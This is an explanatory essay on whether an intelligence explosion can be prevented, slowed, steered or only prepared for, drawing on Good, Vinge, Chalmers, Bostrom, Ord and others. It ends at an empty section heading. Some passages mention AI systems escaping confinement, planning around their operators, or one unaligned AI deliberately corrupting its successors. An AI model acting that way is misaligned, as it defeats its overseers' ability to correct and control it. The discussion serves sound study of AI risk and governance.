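# Whether an intelligence explosion can be prevented, slowed, steered or only prepared for

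## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to control one

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, so that progress becomes much faster than human researchers could make it. For decades, mostly philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers discussed the idea. It has since become a practical matter because the companies that make frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) now use them to help make the next ones. People disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible and, if it is, whether anyone could prevent, slow or steer it, or only prepare for it.

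### Good's argument

Alan Turing expected as early as 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and take control, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence" for a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

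The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that a machine more intelligent than people could design one better than itself. Suppose people design the first such machine. It is at most as good as the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people, so it can design a machine better than any they could, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.

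Good did not think progress would stall at the human level. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build it could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

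The argument can fail in at least two places. One is the size of the steps. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. But Chalmers also considers a sequence in which a 10 percent gain yields a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains never add up to more than about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), presses this kind of doubt: he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. (That is a stronger claim than an intelligence explosion strictly needs. A runaway that made AI research ten times faster for three years and then fizzled would still matter a great deal.)

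The argument's other weak point is the gap between what a machine or a society can do and what it does. Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disasters, a lack of desire to build the next machine, and active prevention. He thought the motives of people or machines were the most likely thing to stop an explosion. So the most careful form of the argument, if it works, shows what happens when nothing stops an explosion, not that an explosion is unstoppable.

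Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually drop this clause. The condition is strange because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, instead of on people to work that out, and the explanation would be useful only if the machine was already cooperative enough to give an honest one.

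Good was nonetheless optimistic in 1965, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat later obtained, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that people could not prevent machines from taking over because of international competition.

### What people mean by "singularity"

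Many writers call an intelligence explosion "the singularity", which causes confusion because the word has several meanings. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Bostrom separated three: a time when technology develops extremely fast, the creation of superhuman intelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything.

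In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, by which he seems to have meant very fast change. Vinge quoted the remark in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but he thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which people would get only a glut of technical riches. Yet he also described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded", which is closer to defining it as a failure of prediction.

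One of these can be true without the others. A new manufacturing technology might transform the economy in five years without any superhuman mind, and a superhuman machine might take decades to produce a better one. Bostrom, who took both fast change and superintelligence seriously, was not at all sure that prediction would fail, since the people who build a superintelligence may be able to influence the values that shape what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), added that the strong versions conflict, because someone who extends a smooth curve of computing progress to the year 2099 cannot also hold that smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable.

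In the stricter mathematical sense, an explosion is growth without limit before a finite date. An old calculation by Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, shows how this could arise. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore happen within four years. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone who works with such models expects a real infinity, since something would break the pattern first.

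### How an AI model helps to build its successor

The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to design and build their successors, whether or not humans still do part of the work.

A company that has a working AI model and wants a better one trains the new model in stages. The most expensive is pretraining, the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining takes a great deal of compute, meaning the amount of calculation and the chips that supply it. Later stages include work on alignment, the attempt to make the system pursue what its developers or users intend. The company also does a lot of ordinary research, such as writing training code and designing, running and interpreting small experiments. The existing model can write much of that code and run many of those experiments, while people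 choose the questions and decide which ideas to try at full scale. The new model then takes over the old one's jobs and does them somewhat better, and work on the next model starts. The time one such cycle takes is the generation time.

Much of this already happens. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of its model research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. *Recursive self-improvement explained*, in Business Standard, describes one such project, in which Anthropic gave its AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably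 supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it after more than 800 cumulative hours. But people chose the problem, and Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026).

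Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, uses the term only for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened and is not inevitable. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it.

Treating an intelligence explosion as a matter of degree is more useful for thinking about control, because a company or government might step in at any stage. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI tools first speed up human researchers, then AI systems handle whole sub-tasks under human direction, and finally they run complete research cycles by themselves. One professor expected that by the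 end "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove the humans.

The words "recursive" and "self" can also mislead. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports on a model that edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Its best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model literally improved itself, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. In the company in the picture above, no model alters itself, but each model's improvements feed into the next. Only gains that accumulate in this way could produce an intelligence explosion.

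The loop can also extend beyond software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip designs, and AI that automates chip production. Software has the shortest delays because each turn of the loop requires only training a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

### Preventing, slowing, steering, preparing

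Preventing an intelligence explosion means ensuring that AI's improvements to AI never compound fast enough to outpace human research. This doesn't require ending AI, or even stopping AI from writing code for AI. Chalmers thought active prevention was entirely possible, but he was much less sure that it could succeed indefinitely.

Delaying an intelligence explosion means making it start later, while slowing one means making it take longer once it has started. Ord lists several restrictions that might do one or the other, including monthly limits on how much capability can grow and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. A pause is a temporary stop to building more capable frontier models. Pacing is milder, since it lets development continue but limits how fast frontier capabilities grow.

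Steering changes how the explosion happens: who runs it, which goals the machines have, and how much safety research comes first. Vinge argued that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid the singularity, but he thought steering might still be possible. He wrote that people would start the process and were free to set its initial conditions, much as small things trigger an avalanche. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

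Preparation means getting society ready for an intelligence explosion without trying to change the explosion itself. For example, a government might secure its computer systems or plan for sudden unemployment without affecting the speed of AI research.

These responses can depend on one another. A six-month delay achieves little if nobody uses the time, and most of its value may lie in the preparation or alignment research it allows. But even if prevention is hopeless, slowing may not be, and an argument against one response is often a poor argument against the others.

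### Prediction and control

A process is controllable if someone can move it to a chosen outcome with the actions available to them. Controllability is easy to confuse with predictability, which is how far ahead and how precisely someone can forecast the process.

Predicting an event is different from being able to control it. Astronomers can give the time of a solar eclipse decades ahead, but nobody can postpone it. A thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees without any forecast of when someone will open a window. It measures the temperature and switches on the heating when the reading falls too low. This works if the readings are frequent enough and the heater is strong enough to replace the lost heat.

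Whether anyone can control an intelligence explosion depends on whether they can measure how fast AI is improving AI and change that speed in time. This may be possible even if nobody knows when the explosion might begin, and a confident forecast of the date would not be enough to make it possible. If, for example, capability rises 10 percent per generation, each generation takes a month, and a regulator sees the figures once a year, capability will roughly triple between readings.

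Steering an intelligence explosion still requires some prediction. People need some idea of which direction their actions will push it, but they do not need to forecast its whole course. A thermostat would be useless if nobody knew whether the heater warmed or cooled the room. Bostrom similarly argued that if people could know nothing about what comes after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

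The thermostat analogy is limited because companies, unlike rooms, can plan around a regulator, and a capable enough machine might plan around its operators.

### Control of the process and control of the machine

Controlling an intelligence explosion involves two separate problems. One is whether governments, companies and publics can control the *development process*, using tools such as laws, treaties and limits on compute to decide whether and how fast anyone builds more capable systems. The other is whether operators can control the *finished machine*, which means being able to direct it, correct it and shut it down. The tools for this are technical and include alignment, monitoring and restrictions on what the machine can reach.

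People could control an AI system without controlling the process of building more capable ones, or the reverse. Suppose a machine follows every instruction perfectly, and the company that owns it orders it to build a successor as fast as it can because a rival is doing the same. The operators control the machine, but society does not control the process, and perhaps neither company does, if each would rather slow down but neither dares to. A treaty that reliably stopped all new training would control the process, but if it were signed a month after someone had built a system that ignores its operators, that system would still be out of control.

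Good's condition that the machine be docile concerns control of the machine itself. His 1998 remark about international competition also concerns the process of development, since it explains why people would keep building such machines despite the danger. Vinge argued separately that competition would make bans on development fail and that a superhuman machine could think its way out of confinement, so someone could accept one argument and reject the other.

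Losing control of the process can lead to losing control of the machines, and vice versa. Ord warns that faster AI development would probably leave safety research behind, so a process that nobody can slow makes machines harder to control. He also notes that a single unaligned AI inside the loop could deliberately corrupt every later system. The two problems become harder to separate as AI does more of the research. While people do most of the work, a company can halt it by telling its staff to stop. Once machines do most of it, the company can halt it only if the machines obey or someone can cut off their compute.

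## The argument that if it can happen, it will

The best-known argument that nobody can control development comes from Vinge (1993), who wrote in the original version of his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. The claim also covers an intelligence explosion, since he expected greater-than-human intelligence to set off a runaway. His argument takes up about a paragraph and leaves some steps unstated.

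### Vinge's premises and his evidence

Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are able to build a greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Each advance in automation gives whoever has it an advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
3. The advantage is so compelling that if one group forbids an advance, by law or by custom, some other group will get it first.
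4. So no law or custom can stop the advances.
5. Enough advances in a row lead to greater-than-human intelligence.
6. So if people can build a greater-than-human intelligence, somebody will.

Nearly all of Vinge's evidence is for the claim that such an intelligence is feasible. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and he extrapolated the trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also cited a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a brain. They disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority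 suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case computers might be less powerful than the brain by a factor of ten billion.

He also counted several routes to the goal. Besides AI, he listed computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. In a later talk Vinge (2010) called this breadth one of the strongest arguments that the singularity is likely, since hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one route or another, many of them without knowing it. Breadth also makes a ban harder. A law against AI would leave the other routes open, and a law against all of them would have to cover a good part of computer science. (This was a better point in 1993 than it is today, because AI has pulled so far ahead of the other routes.)

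Vinge gave reasoning but hardly any evidence for the claim that bans fail. He mentioned science fiction stories in which laws forbid thinking machines, but no real technology that a government had tried and failed to ban.

### The signs that it was not coming

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Progress would end, though the period would probably look like a golden age.

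In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned programmers against trusting trend extrapolations or any single grand projection, and offered the singularity as one of four scenarios. In the other three, computing collapses, software stagnates for good, or governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested half-jokingly that the usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. If a tenfold better computer made software one step more useful, a millionfold better computer would make it only six steps more useful.

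*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) gives the fullest account of how the singularity could fail to happen. In this scenario, big software projects fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop asking for faster hardware that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and in time even basic research suffers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined old nerds in care homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

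Most of these symptoms have not appeared. One was that human engineers would go on writing the software, but AI models now write much of the code for their successors. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion and called the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Trend lines are a poor reason to believe in anything as large as the singularity, but the evidence that it is feasible no longer depends on them.

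None of this supports the claim about bans, though. The failures Vinge described in these talks are technical or catastrophic. He did list "preventing the future" as something people might do with a good scenario, with a "maybe" in front of it, but he described no world in which people prevent the singularity by deciding against it.

Vinge's later talks sound less certain. In September 2005 he said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely scenario that was not a catastrophe, and he again called it the most likely such scenario in 2007 and 2010. His new doubt was mainly about whether the singularity could happen. In the same 2005 talk he still held that there were very good arguments that banning research is futile. But the catastrophes he discussed are an exception to his 1993 slogan that if the singularity can happen, it will, because a nuclear war could stop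 something that was possible.

### From "nobody can control it" to "nobody can avoid it"

Vinge's 1993 essay says that superhuman intelligence would lead to a runaway beyond any hope of control. He wrote that the machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he thought confining it was impractical. These claims are about controlling such a machine, though readers can easily take them to mean that nobody can prevent the runaway either.

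Even if nobody could control a machine, it does not follow that anyone has to build it. People have a good deal of control over whether an atomic bomb goes off, though nobody can control it in the microsecond after it does.

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues that the supposed value of superintelligence is, if anything, a reason not to build it. This is a reply to people who say that superintelligence is too valuable to leave alone, like a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. Borretti argues that it might make the economy grow explosively, but humans would probably neither take part in that economy nor benefit from it. The same goes for military value, because a machine that a general cannot direct is not a weapon.

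Vinge says that people will build the machine because of the advantage it gives them, but also that they will not be able to control it. If they cannot control it, it is hard to see what lasting advantage they get.

There are at least two ways to repair the argument. One is that nobody knows which advance is the last safe one. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who would say they had only been adjusting some parameters. In that case each step benefits the builder until one is disastrous, and by then it is too late. The other is that people disagree about the danger. A builder only has to *believe* it can control the machine, so an overconfident builder will go ahead where a careful one would stop.

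Both repairs seem plausible, but they support a weaker conclusion than Vinge's. Vinge claimed that the explosion would happen even if all governments understood the threat and were terrified of it. In the repaired versions, it happens because people are ignorant or mistaken about where the danger lies, and better measurement or better arguments might fix some of that. Even without knowing where the danger began, a terrified government would have a reason to stop well short of it.

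### From "someone would gain" to "someone will"

Even if the machine would benefit whoever built it, that isn't enough to get it built. Somebody has to be able to build it, think the gain is worth the risk and the likely punishment, and finish before anyone stops them.

Vinge's claim that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first" depends on someone being outside the ban's reach. With a national law, someone usually is. When Chalmers discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI of human level or above, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. But that reasoning applies to one country acting alone. If all governments were as frightened as Vinge supposes, they could in principle pass the same law, and then only a government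 that cheated or a group that hid could get there first.

So a lot depends on how many groups are capable of building the machine. Imagine that each capable group has a 10 percent chance per year of deciding to go ahead regardless, and that the groups decide independently. With 20 groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead in a given year is about 88 percent. With two groups it is 19 percent. (The numbers are made up, and real groups watch each other closely, so their decisions are not independent. But the gap between the two cases is large enough to survive a lot of correction.)

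Borretti thinks the true number is very small. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly and hire the same few people from each other. He says only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear weapon. He doubts that something so centralised can be inevitable.

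Two is probably an undercount, since Borretti himself names DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a third place these researchers move between. The work also may not stay centralised, because methods spread and computing gets cheaper. Vinge could also answer that one determined rival is enough. Still, a process that depends on a handful of firms with enormous, visible budgets is much easier to target with a law than the loose global enterprise Vinge had in mind. Borretti expects that if Americans can see that building superintelligence would be a catastrophe, the Chinese can see it too. That gives both sides a reason to agree to stop, though each would also need some assurance that the other was stopping.

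Borretti's other examples are weaker. He points out that rich countries routinely give up valuable things, such as nuclear power and new housing, because they worry more about the downside than the upside. This is a good answer to the claim that profit always wins, though he exaggerates when he calls nuclear power effectively illegal everywhere. But a country that builds too few houses does not usually fear that this will give its rivals a military advantage, and military advantage is a large part of Vinge's case.

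Vinge also argued in the 1993 essay that competition would undermine attempts to build strict rules into the machine's mind. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. If he is right, reducing competition would both slow the machines' development and make them easier to keep safe.

### From "eventually" to "soon"

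The word "inevitable" can be misleading because it sets no time limit. Almost anything might happen over a million years, and Borretti complains that people go from there to concluding that we might as well build superintelligence today. He compares this to reasoning that since I will die someday, I may as well die now. He proposes attaching a number of years to the word. Someone who calls superintelligence "10-inevitable" is claiming that it will arrive within ten years whatever anyone does, which is a much stronger claim than that it will arrive at some point.

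Suppose a worldwide ban has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year. It has about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years, but less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 200. The claim that "no ban holds" is therefore true of this ban if it means that the ban won't last forever, but more likely false than true if it means that the ban won't last a generation.

Vinge based his dates on the trend in computer hardware, and his argument about competition doesn't establish how quickly a rival will step in. If the leading group abstains and its nearest rival is three years behind, the advance arrives up to three years later. That delay may or may not be worth what the leading group gives up, but it is enough for someone who only wanted to slow things down.

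Chalmers was more careful about timing, defending only the claim that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless something prevented it. In a reply, Prinz (2013) took this to mean that superintelligence was "likely, but not quite inevitable".

### The technological completion conjecture

Some versions of the argument are stronger than Vinge's. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them.

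The argument does not depend on a race. If nobody funds a certain line of research, work elsewhere still improves instruments and general understanding. Eventually somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Funding decisions therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive but not, in the long run, which ones arrive. By this reasoning, a ban on training large AI models might hold for decades and still fail in the end, because ordinary progress in chips, mathematics and neuroscience had made the forbidden step easy.

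Bostrom noted that the conjecture is not true by definition and gave two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that people never manage it, however long they try. Or people might continue to do science in general but never develop a particular technology that they could have developed. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Citing the conjecture as proof that such a ban is impossible would therefore be circular, because anyone who thinks the ban could work already thinks the conjecture could have an exception.

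The conjecture applies only if development does not effectively cease, and Bostrom noted that someone could accept it and still expect development to stop before it is complete. This is little comfort to people who want to prevent an intelligence explosion, since giving up science altogether would be a terrible loss. The conjecture also gives no timeline.

Bostrom also distinguished obtaining a capability from using it. People might know how to build a superintelligence and choose not to. The conjecture does not rule this out, but for AI it is a rather fragile form of safety, since a single group that used the knowledge might be enough to end it.

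Bostrom also defined technology to include institutions and procedures as well as machines. On that definition, reliable ways of detecting and stopping forbidden AI projects may be among the capabilities that people will eventually obtain. The important question is then whether people obtain them before someone builds the forbidden AI, and Bostrom said that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

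### Competition as a filter

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops partly under its own momentum and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many scholars think it is mistaken because, when they study any particular invention closely, they find people making choices. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to defend part of it. He suggests that both sides can be correct at different scales, and that military and economic competition makes technological change look determined at the large scale.

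The argument is that competition works as a filter. A state may have reasons to reject a useful weapon, and a company may dislike a new machine, but over time those that turn down a large advantage tend to lose wars or customers, or else give in and copy their rivals. So although each decision looks like a free choice when studied alone, nearly all the survivors a century later have the technology.

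This argument improves on Vinge's because it explains how "someone will" can be true without naming a particular actor. It is probably the best reason to think gradual automation will continue under almost any set of national policies.

The argument is less convincing for the last step. Selection by competition needs time and a supply of competitors, and it favours whatever helps its adopters survive. It should weed out groups that are ruined by the uncontrollable machines they build, but that is reassuring only if the damage is local and other groups survive to learn from it. If a single failure ruins everyone, earlier rounds of competition are poor evidence either way. Competitors can also sometimes agree to limit the competition itself, and the more completely they do so, the weaker the selection becomes.

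### What might get in the way

Chalmers listed defeaters, which he defined as whatever stops intelligent systems from creating other intelligent systems when they are already able to. If the term covered anything that prevents a singularity, the claim that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters" would be nearly empty.

Chalmers assumed that anyone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters therefore come in two kinds. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. He remarked that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or another resource, though he expected there would be enough for many generations of machines. Motivational defeaters include reluctance, which might grow as an intelligence explosion gets closer, and active prevention by legal, financial or military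 means.

Vinge in effect claims that the motivational defeaters, which Chalmers thought the most likely, will not prevent an explosion. Even if most people are unwilling to proceed, he argues, competition will lead someone else to do so. This disagreement is about people and politics, and Chalmers said explicitly that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot settle it. But he thought proponents of an explosion have to make the case that there will be no defeaters. Vinge's one sentence about competitive advantage, which is not supported by historical cases, does not come close to making that case.

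Chalmers also raised a possibility that Vinge left out, that the machines themselves might decline to create successors. Their designers might have made them unwilling, or they might conclude that it was not in their interest. One could reply that a single machine eager to build better machines would be enough to make the singularity inevitable. Chalmers accepted that this may be right if that machine is the first of its kind. If it comes later, other machines may be able to hold it back. So even after greater-than-human AI exists, it may still be possible to prevent the singularity, though machines rather than people might make that decision.

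### Inevitability as a story

Some critics focus more on how the argument serves the people who make it than on whether it is sound. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He writes that when technology executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". If superintelligence is coming anyway, the public can only decide whom to trust with it, and the companies present themselves as the ones to trust.

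He also describes how the prophecy could become self-fulfilling. Investors fund general AI because it seems near, researchers take jobs where they think the future is being built, and governments hold off on regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. This leaves other kinds of AI research short of money and people. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to a competitor that might be less careful.

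This is not a very strong objection to Vinge's reasoning. An argument can be convenient for someone and still be correct, and in 1993 Vinge was a mathematician and novelist with no AI company to protect. He wrote that he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away rather than twenty. O'Sullivan adds that since the mid-twentieth century, experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. That objection was stronger before AI systems began doing a large share of AI research.

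The point about self-fulfilment is much more interesting. Chalmers's likeliest defeaters are motivational, and a widespread belief that prevention is hopeless would remove them. The West Point discussion is a small example: people who expect a rival to build the machine see no point in trying to prevent it. If beliefs like that are part of what drives the process, then the process is not inevitable in the strict sense, since different beliefs might lead to a different result. (Changing them might be very hard. If nine laboratories out of ten lose faith in inevitability, the tenth can carry on.)

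Not everyone in the industry now makes this argument. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to stop taking superintelligence for granted and asking only how to build it safely, Common Dreams reported. He also wrote that superintelligence was arriving, and that a good future probably required the whole industry to depart from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. An executive can easily deny that superintelligence is inevitable while continuing to build it. Vinge would have predicted roughly this, since a company that dislikes where the race is going can still be unwilling to leave it.

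### How much the avalanche gives back

Vinge concluded that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he immediately qualified this. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and argued that because people start the process, they can set its initial conditions and make events less hostile than they might have been.

In a September 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted two kinds of transition and said he wanted people to try for the slower one. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours, with no more obvious warning than comes before an avalanche or an earthquake, and it might well be impossible to plan for rationally. A "soft takeoff" would take years, and he saw many reasons to be hopeful about it. His main suggestion was intelligence amplification, using computers to make human minds more capable, so that researchers could keep up as the transition approached. He admitted that this might not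 slow the transition, but he thought it could allow some thoughtful control over it. In a 2010 talk he again compared what he saw to an avalanche, and he described humans as a kind of "first mover", able to keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them.

Real avalanches suggest that he could have conceded more. Ski patrols use explosives to set off small slides when nobody is below, so that the snow does not build up into a large one. Above some villages, fences keep the snow from starting to slide. Nobody can stop an avalanche halfway down the mountain, but people can choose much of what happens before then.

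The freedom to choose initial conditions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Suppose a fast route to superhuman intelligence gives its owner a large advantage and a slow route gives less. A soft takeoff then requires everyone who could take the fast route to turn it down, but according to Vinge's premise about competition, if one group turns it down, another will take it. Either the premise has exceptions, in which case there may also be exceptions for prevention and delay, or people can choose only initial conditions that don't put them at a disadvantage to their rivals.

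Intelligence amplification fits the second reading well. Vinge liked it partly because thousands of researchers were already working on it for ordinary reasons, so nobody had to give anything up. But he was not sure it was a push in the right direction. He thought his friend Mike Gannis had raised a valid objection, that humans carry the effects of millions of years of violent evolution, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive than people who had given themselves godlike powers.

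## How the feedback loop speeds up, stalls or can be slowed

AI research might speed up without end, settle at a higher speed or stall. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each improvement takes.

AI research uses labour and compute to produce better models, which then add to the labour. A better model doesn't add chips, though it may find ways to get more out of existing ones. Labour can therefore grow through the loop in a way that compute can't, and much of the dispute about intelligence explosions is about how much this matters.

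### Returns to research

Many mathematical models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the returns to research, or how much faster progress becomes as capability rises.

If r is 0, better AI does not speed up research, and capability grows in a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, research speeds up less than proportionally as AI improves. At r = 0.5, for example, AI that is four times as capable makes research only twice as fast. At r = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of research, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. At r = 2, each takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many fit into two years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

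The change at r = 1 is fairly gradual. At r = 1.1 each doubling is only about 7 percent shorter than the last, and at r = 0.9 it is about 7 percent longer. After a thousandfold gain in capability, a doubling would take half as long as the first one at r = 1.1 and twice as long at r = 0.9. Growth at r = 1.1 does end in a singularity, but only after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. People would have a long time to react, though they might spend much of it unsure whether r was above or below 1.

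To say what determines r, Ord uses a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because twice as many people working at once get less than twice as much done, since they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. The term β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. With a fixed number of researchers and any positive β, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

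AI changes this because the researchers are then part of what the research improves. Suppose AI does all the work, and A measures how much of it a given amount of compute can do. Research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

so that r = 1 + λ − β. If compute stays fixed, growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, which means that the benefit of extra AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ at 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up research by about 50 percent. If β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and progress explodes. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and progress keeps slowing relative to the level already reached. (These values are only illustrations.)

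Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the *quantity* of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. But the model has no term for the compute that experiments use, so it ignores how a shortage of chips could slow research, however many AI researchers there are.

### Why generation time matters so much

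These equations treat progress as continuous, but models arrive in steps. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, too quick for most people to notice. In AI research the steps can take months or years. Software that wraps around a model can rewrite itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

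Ord proves that, once a model of the loop includes these steps, capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every finite level as the generations go on. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains is still finite. If the total is finite, infinitely many generations fit in, and even small gains can add up to infinity.

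A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the times approach zero but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation is vastly better than the last. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is two years, and there is a singularity even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

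This result fits the calculation that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky, in which successive doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on, so that speed reaches infinity at year 4. Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985).

Now suppose that no generation can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because training and testing a new model always takes that long. The doublings then arrive at 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. Computing speed is 32 times its starting value by year 4, and after that it rises 16-fold every year. This growth is extremely fast but finite, and its percentage rate no longer increases.

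If the shortest possible generation were one year instead, the gain by year 4 would be eightfold, and speed would only double each year afterwards. So lengthening the minimum generation time from three months to a year cuts annual growth from 16-fold to twofold. (This assumes that each generation still brings just one doubling. Researchers who had to wait longer might fit more improvements into each generation.)

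Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches a plausible course in which progress first runs at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens generation times, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. It could level off well short of the limits of intelligence, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data have their own limits.

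But an explosion can be dangerous without being infinite. Ord warns that even if progress only became ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress. While a legislature spent two years passing a law, AI would advance as much as it would have in twenty years at the old rate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

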